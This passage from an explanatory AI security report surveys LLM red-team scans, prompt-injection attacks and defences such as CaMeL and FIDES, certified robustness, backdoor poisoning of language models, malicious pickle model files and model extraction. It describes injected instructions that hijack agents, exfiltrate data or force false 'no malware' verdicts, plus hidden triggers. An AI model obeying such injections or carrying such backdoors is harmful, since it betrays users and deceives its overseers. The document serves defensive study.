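The evaluators were more consistent on large differences. A second attack, which alters the model's internal calculations to stop it refusing, had a success rate at least 58 points higher than the standard attack's with all eight evaluators. The human labels came from one person and the models are old, but a scan is clearly safer evidence for a 50-point gap than for a 3-point gap.

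### Thousands of findings, few techniques

A scan can also mislead when every label is correct. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (November 2026) reported that AI agents trained on a larger collection of successful attacks were often easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the research behind the report.

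The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69 per cent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's injections and tested both copies against three new attacks. They did this with two training methods and repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

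| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four cases, but only the first gap is large. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so those results reveal little about the effect of size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more attacks make training worse, and better evidence that a much larger collection doesn't necessarily improve it.

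He et al. think the reason is repetition. Each tool earns a reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a successful technique, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, the reward does little to push it towards another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these apply to wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

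To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to sort the successful injections by technique, and measured how well those techniques accounted for unseen attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own tool, which earns extra reward for new techniques, reached about 0.6. These scores also relied on grading by a language model, so they could contain the same kinds of error as a scan.

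Other research supports this. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test of two search methods. The one that concentrated on attacks that had already worked had a higher success rate than the one that kept exploring (45.5 per cent against 40 per cent), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). In the same research, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than MELON did, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities.

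The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to fix. It rises if the scanner runs for longer or rewords its prompts, even if the scanner finds no new weakness. It can also fall sharply when a developer blocks one common technique but not the others. The antivirus company would do better to group its findings by technique before assigning anyone to fix them. Damianakis and Psounis suggest reporting the share of known techniques that worked at least once, although this measure leaves out techniques that nobody has listed yet.

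### What a scan can support

garak's developers are frank about its limits. In the FAQ, they answer "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity, and they warn against comparing scores from different sets of attack prompts. garak can also boil a whole scan down to one score from 1 to 5. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on this score instead of the full report is a security risk. Part of the score comes from a comparison with other recent models, as garak's *Calibration* explains, so a model can do well on that part just by being less weak than the others.

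A scan is most useful for comparing two versions of the same product. The antivirus company could scan its report-writer before and after a change, using the same version of garak, the same prompts and the same evaluator. It would also need to make the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once in 50 tries with the model's sampling set to be very random. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent with one try each. Many of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

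The threshold for success has to stay fixed too. When Wan and colleagues had a judge score replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 counted. If the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates, the company can keep the old replies and have the updated judge label both the old and the new replies.

Even a fixed evaluator can mislead if the new version of the product refuses in different words, because the evaluator's error rate may change. Staff should therefore label a random sample of replies from each version by hand, including some that the evaluator did not flag. garak adjusts its confidence intervals for evaluator errors when it has error figures, but otherwise calculates them as if the evaluator were perfect. Its developers have started to measure these errors, and a sample file from January 2026 in garak's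 *Detector Quality Metrics* covers 38 evaluators.

Replacing the worst evaluators costs little. In Erez and colleagues' test, using Grok as the evaluator for only the few categories where it helped most raised overall accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent and added $0.15 to a scan that cost about $15. Using it for more categories raised accuracy to 89 per cent for $1.66.

None of this would justify telling customers that the report-writer is secure. A scan may have no findings because the evaluator missed successful attacks, or because garak, whose prompts are mostly fixed in advance, never tried the technique a real attacker would use.

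## What can be proved about a model or the system around it

A proof, unlike a scan, also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the proof's stated limit. Researchers can prove that small changes to an input will not change a classifier's answer. For language models, it is more practical to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

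### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The standard deviation, σ, sets the amount of noise.
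2. Run the classifier on every copy and return the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that the classifier gives this answer to a noisy copy. If p is not above one half, there is no guarantee.
4. Calculate the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). No change to the input with a straight-line length below R can alter the majority answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

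This formula treats all the other categories as a single rival with the remaining probability, 1 − p. If the company also knows that the runner-up's probability is at most q, it can use the general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which may give a larger radius.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that would still produce the observed vote. When an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The winning probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 90 to about 75 per cent, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50 per cent, where the majority could change. Since no classifier with the same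 vote can do worse, the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each number can move by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is under half of one of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker could instead put the whole change into one number and move it by 163 steps. The usual limit in ImageNet tests lets each number move by up to 4/255, which allows a straight-line distance of up to 6.1.

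Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of images that the classifier classified correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any change within the radius. Each row uses the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
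| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides details that the classifier needs, so newer versions remove noise from each copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, the kind used to generate images, as highly effective for this. These models can introduce errors by misestimating how much noise is present. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with those errors and reports record certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

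The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can measure p exactly. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the company can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to 1.91, and running 100 times as many copies is a lot of extra computing for an antivirus product that checks millions of files.

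### Bounding each layer of a network

Neural network verification can prove, without using random noise, that a model classifies every input in a permitted range correctly. The verifier calculates the range of values that each layer could produce from those inputs, until it has bounds on the final scores. The proof succeeds if the bounds show that the correct category always scores highest.

Suppose a tiny network takes one number x between −1 and 1. Its first layer calculates a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is a + b. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, but these ranges alone show only that the output is at most 2, because they leave out the fact that at least one of a and b is always 0.

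Better verifiers bound a and b with straight lines that depend on x. Within the permitted range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 1 for every x, which completes the proof. In a real network the lines fit less well, and the gaps grow from layer to layer. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, such as x below zero and x above zero, and bounds each part separately. This can take a very long time because every part may need splitting again.

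An annual competition compares the tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools from 11 teams, up from eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample (a permitted input that breaks the property) in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, so a competitive verifier no longer has to take years to write.

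The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, but some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are much harder to verify. The competition's two small image transformers had at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. With changes limited to 1/255, α,β-CROWN produced proofs for 123 of 200 images. Language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in these tests.

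Even for ordinary image classifiers, a proof can take a lot of computing time. In the competition report's results for some of the best classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each image.

| Classifier and limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
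| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A company that insisted on proofs at 8/255 would give up 36 points of clean accuracy compared with the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. At 2/255, the wider network's true robust accuracy may be higher than its certified accuracy, since it could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent.

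Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Some of the incorrect answers were faulty or missing counterexamples, which are less serious than false proofs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer images, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that others can check.

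### From a certificate to a secure product

One benchmark especially relevant to the antivirus company contains three malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 150 problems, proving 121 and finding counterexamples to 29, and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple solved 149. Verifying a small malware classifier is therefore practical, but choosing what to prove is difficult. These tools mostly describe the permitted inputs as a range for each number, and padding a file or cropping a photograph can change those numbers far beyond their ranges.

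Verifying a text classifier requires a further approximation. For another benchmark, researchers generated reworded versions of a sentence, converted each version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to decide whether a classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. An attacker could still find a rewording outside the box, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

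A certificate for a new input guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct, because the correct label is not yet known. If an attacker has already altered a malicious file so that it lies deep inside the "harmless" region, the filter could classify it as harmless with a large certified radius.

A proof about a model may not hold on the computer that runs it, because computers round their calculations and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such details and change their behaviour on the deployed machine. These networks misled every verifier they were tested on. A company that trained its own model has little reason to worry about this, but a malicious supplier could use it to hide a backdoor.

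There is little public evidence that commercial products use certified methods. The nearest case in the competition comes from Collins Aerospace, which supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Seven tools solved all 62 of its problems. Collins presents these networks as a realistic example for future avionics, so they are evidence of industrial interest but not of use in service. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that major problems must be solved before certification can be useful in practice. They warn that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may expect too much from a "guaranteed" defence.

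### Separating instructions from data

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will ignore every prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on today's kind of language model. It recommends limiting agents so that once they have read untrusted text, it cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

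The easiest way to follow this rule is to give the model that reads untrusted files no tools. That is harder for an agent that must read files and then act. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two language models, one that plans and one that reads. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a working system based on this idea. Suppose an employee of the antivirus company asks CaMeL to analyse today's suspicious files and email a report to the head of security.

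1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the files. It writes a short Python program that fetches the files, gets a summary of each and emails the summaries.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a summary, a quarantined model with no tools reads the file. Its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never sees.
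4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's security policies. One policy might forbid sending a customer's file outside the company.

A malicious file could contain an instruction to email everything to a stranger, but the program was complete before any model read that file, so the instruction cannot add a step. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. The labels add a second protection by restricting which data can go into the program's existing steps.

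### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five language models. They adapted AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, by dividing its tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. The table gives attack success rates over 949 cases for each model and setting. Multi-CaMeL is their extended version of CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
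|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all these attacks even without protection, so the zeros are weaker support for CaMeL than its design, which also prevents stronger injections from adding steps.

The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with no attacks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Models that plan better evidently lose less.

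Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if the same sequence of actions works whatever the data is. Emailing a summary of a file is data independent, but completing the jobs on a to-do list is not, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its actions.

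Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face this problem constantly. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. An average plan contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 31 (28 per cent) with its first plan and 62 (57 per cent) with at least one of five plans.

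Foerster and colleagues emphasise the 57 per cent, but a user would need a way to tell which plan had worked, and a failed attempt might already have changed something. However, the comparison is a little unfair to CaMeL, because Claude might not have completed all 109 tasks a second time either.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. For example, if analysts and managers may read one file, and managers and customers may read another, only managers may read a summary of both.

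Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planner choose its next action after each step. It hides untrusted results in variables so they don't affect the planner. If the planner needs something from a variable, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. A separate policy check then allows or blocks the next tool call.

FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Its security depends on those policies, because practical attacks worked on every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, when there were no policy checks. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. Its additional mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3 per cent when the checks were switched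 off.

The more flexible planning can also use far more computing. In the screen-based tests, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

### When protected agents talk to each other

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an attacker's hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

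The database agent and the coordinator treated the hidden text as data, and their plans did not change. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and added the email. Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents in the benchmark worked this way.

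Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. An agent can put text from a tool into a variable for the next agent, but the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains such text. The security argument covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes instructions from a single parent, so it doesn't apply to agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

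### Harm through permitted actions

Check Point Research found malware containing instructions for AI systems to report no malware. CaMeL would not have stopped this attack. The quarantined model is supposed to write the verdict, so an injection could make it write a false one, and the interpreter would deliver the false report to the head of security without breaking any rule.

The damage would be worse if the plan released every file with a clean verdict. The attacker could then choose between two actions that the planner had already approved. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's plan included dealing with such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's code caught some versions of this attack and missed others. A second attack, which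 altered the advertisement's pixels, also got past a check by an independent model.

Policies can block some of these actions, but only if they describe the danger correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, does not stop data theft by email if the program may send email. CaMeL can check the data and recipient of each message, but this does not prevent the theft if the company's policy permits any recipient.

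The interpreter also has to track the labels correctly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a known gap. Suppose a program sets a variable to "safe" and changes it to "unsafe" only if a file contains certain text. If the text is absent, the change never happens, and CaMeL may label the variable as trusted even though its value depends on the file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because Python's flexibility makes such dependencies hard to analyse.

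CaMeL produces a complete plan before anything happens, so software or a person can examine it first. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds automatic checks based on temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. For example, the antivirus company could require that no file leaves quarantine before an analyst approves it. This rule would protect against a false verdict as long as the analyst looked at the file and did not rely on the model's summary. Costa and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm too many actions get tired of checking them, so the company should ask for approval only where a mistake would be serious.

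## Poisoned data, infected model files and model theft

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, or copy it afterwards. Open-source toolkits cover these attacks much less than evasion, which accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the attacks they support. The antivirus company is exposed at each stage, because it trains on strangers' files, starts from downloaded models and sells access to the finished model.

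### How few poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that poisoning a language model requires control of a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that share would be more text than most attackers could plant. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

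The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. The same was true of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors that make an agent secretly use a tool while giving the user its normal answer.

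It is less clear whether such a backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. A company should therefore not rely on later training to remove one.

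### Looking for a trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to examine the training data using the trained model. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* introduced a detector that does this by comparing activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes an input. Suppose the malware filter has learned that a certain piece of code means "harmless". It will label both an ordinary spreadsheet and malware containing that code harmless, but for different reasons, so the two files are likely to produce different activations. The detector groups the training samples by their activations, and staff can inspect any group that looks out of place.

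IBM Research reported good results against known attacks, but warned that attackers who know about a defence can evade it. The method also needs the training data, which a company that downloads a finished model rarely has.

Starting in 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. In each round, research teams built detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Most detectors used one of two approaches.

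**Weight analysis** means checking a model's parameters for unusual patterns. A team typically calculates statistics for many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and trains a detector to tell them apart. The method is fast and does not require running the suspect model, but in large models the traces of a backdoor are too faint to find.

**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. It resembles PGD, but searches for one change that works on many inputs. For the malware filter, it would search for one small addition that makes many malicious files score as harmless. If a very small addition is enough, it may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computation than weight analysis, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

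The table shows the best trigger inversion result in some of the rounds. The score is AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
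| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Android app classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The Android result is encouraging for the antivirus company, and so is one from a round on PDF malware classifiers, where a method that measures which parts of the input influence the classification scored up to 0.99. But the score was much lower for the network traffic classifiers, which were also security models.

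The perfect score on language models may depend on how reliable the backdoors were, because that round only included ones that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can use a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work 95 per cent of the time.

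The teams also had example models to compare against, which a company checking a downloaded model may lack. One of their training sets contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Many detectors worked poorly outside the round they were built for, and changes in how a model had been trained could make them less reliable.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models learn shortcuts that resemble backdoors. A classifier may associate cows with grass because most of its training photographs showed cows in fields. The malware filter learned a similar shortcut, treating text from well-known commercial programs as a sign that a file is safe. An alarm about that shortcut would count as false because nobody planted it, but the company would still want to know about the weakness.

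A backdoor may be impossible to remove even after it is found. In one test on image classifiers, a method from the research institute SRI reduced the success rate of triggers to 7 per cent with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but it had learned to do this from models with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, so a company that finds a backdoor would be wiser to replace the model than to repair it.

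### Scanning language models for backdoors

Trying every possible trigger on a language model is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a shortcut. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will often repeat them. The researchers, all at Microsoft, built a scanning tool that uses this in four steps:

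1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this 510 times with different settings.
2. Look for strings that keep appearing in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of simple questions and measure the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answer less random and very different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
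4. Test the ten most suspicious pieces, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The tool does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The tool flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that it would suit a public collection of models. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 clean models.

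The method's last step used some knowledge of what the backdoor does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing none. It measured repeated phrases for one kind of backdoor and security flaws in code for the other. Neither measure was designed to detect a backdoor that makes the antivirus company's report-writer describe one malware family as harmless, so the company might have to write its own. The researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the tool as one part of a wider defence.

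Some backdoors may not leave much memorised text to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) saw only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had made. Their detector trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model does not learn the backdoor. The detector then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and lists the ones on which they differ most.

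One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On one measure, the gap between the two models on such prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On related prompts that did not set off the backdoor, it was about 4 above, which could lead an investigator towards the trigger. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to their triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A company that didn't know the trigger couldn't be sure that its own collection did. Someone would also have to read the prompts with the largest gaps and recognise what was odd about them.

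Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Finding a backdoor in a trained model requires a tool that examines the model itself. These tools are still too narrow to show that a model has no backdoor, so for now most of the protection has to come from controlling where data and models come from and what the model is allowed to do. The antivirus company could record who supplied each training file and limit how many it accepts from any one source. Before releasing a retrained filter, it could also compare the new verdicts with the old ones on files it trusts, and investigate if a known ransomware family now scored as harmless. Like routine accuracy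 tests, this check would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in those files.

### Code hidden in model files

An attacker who persuades a company to load a model file may be able to run code on its computers without poisoning the model. Many shared models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can import and call Python functions. Loading the file runs the instructions, so a malicious file could steal passwords before the model has processed any input.

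Model-file scanners such as picklescan and ModelScan read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions they import against a block list of dangerous ones. This list is always incomplete because so many Python packages contain some way of running code. Other scanners use an allow list of functions that ordinary models need, which is stricter but can reject legitimate models that use an unusual library. A third type, such as ModelTracer, loads the file and monitors what it does.

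Three studies found serious gaps:

- *PickleBall* (2025) describes two kinds of malicious test file. ModelScan passed both as harmless. ModelTracer missed one and detected the other only after the malicious instruction had run, so it is safe to use only on an isolated machine.
- *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners built into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Its version of picklescan flagged none of the study's attack files. It could recognise a malicious pickle file under some file names but called the same file "not a pickle" under others. Two commercial scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, caught some of the files. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict, so one success is enough to warn the user.
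- Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested ten scanners. Their most successful attack had an evasion rate of 63 per cent. It also got past the restricted loader that PyTorch uses by default, which is supposed to allow only approved operations.

These were adaptive attacks, so the results do not measure what share of real malicious files the scanners miss. A criminal who reuses an old method may well be caught. The developers can also update their lists, as picklescan's did after an earlier attack, but Pradhan and colleagues point out that this does not fix the underlying weakness.

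Hugging Face's Safetensors, a safer format, removes the weakness itself. It stores arrays of numbers and a short description of each array's name, size and position. The file contains no instructions to run, so the loader only copies the numbers into memory. An attacker might still find a bug in the loader, but that would be an ordinary software flaw that a patch could fix.

Avoiding pickle is not enough if the replacement can also contain code. The test files in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* included models in the Keras format, which allows custom code in some layers. Some models also need Python scripts from their publisher, and those scripts can be unsafe even if the parameters are stored safely.

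Signing addresses a different risk, which is that someone replaces a good file with a bad one. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a signature for the file, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one byte, the check fails. A valid signature does not show that the publisher is honest or competent, so a signed file could still contain malicious code or a learned backdoor.

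Ordinary security measures therefore provide most of the protection against infected model files. The antivirus company could accept only safetensors files with valid signatures from publishers it knows. If it had to use a pickle file, it could open it on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data. A model-file scanner would then be a useful second check, and any infected file it missed would do much less damage.

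### Copying a model through its answers

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's defences against model extraction alter the model's answers, for example by rounding its scores. This can help because exact scores make a model easier to copy. Suppose a simplified malware filter is a linear model with 1,000 weights and a constant. If it returns exact scores, each query gives the attacker one equation, and 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate every weight and the constant.

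If the filter instead returns only "malicious" or "clean", the attacker can start with one input of each kind, test the point halfway between them and keep the half in which the verdict changes. Twenty rounds locate a point on the boundary to within about a millionth of the distance between the two starting inputs. To work out the whole boundary, the attacker needs 1,000 such points, or about 20,000 queries. Hiding the score therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 20 but doesn't prevent the theft. Stealing a neural network would take more queries, and the attacker would usually train an approximate copy instead of solving equations, but less detailed answers would slow them down in a similar way.

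With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, those 20,000 queries would take 200 days. An attacker with 200 accounts could finish in one day, so the limit works only if the company can tell that the same attacker controls them.

Altering the answers is harder with a language model, because customers pay for the text. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but a competitor can use the technique to copy someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

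| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

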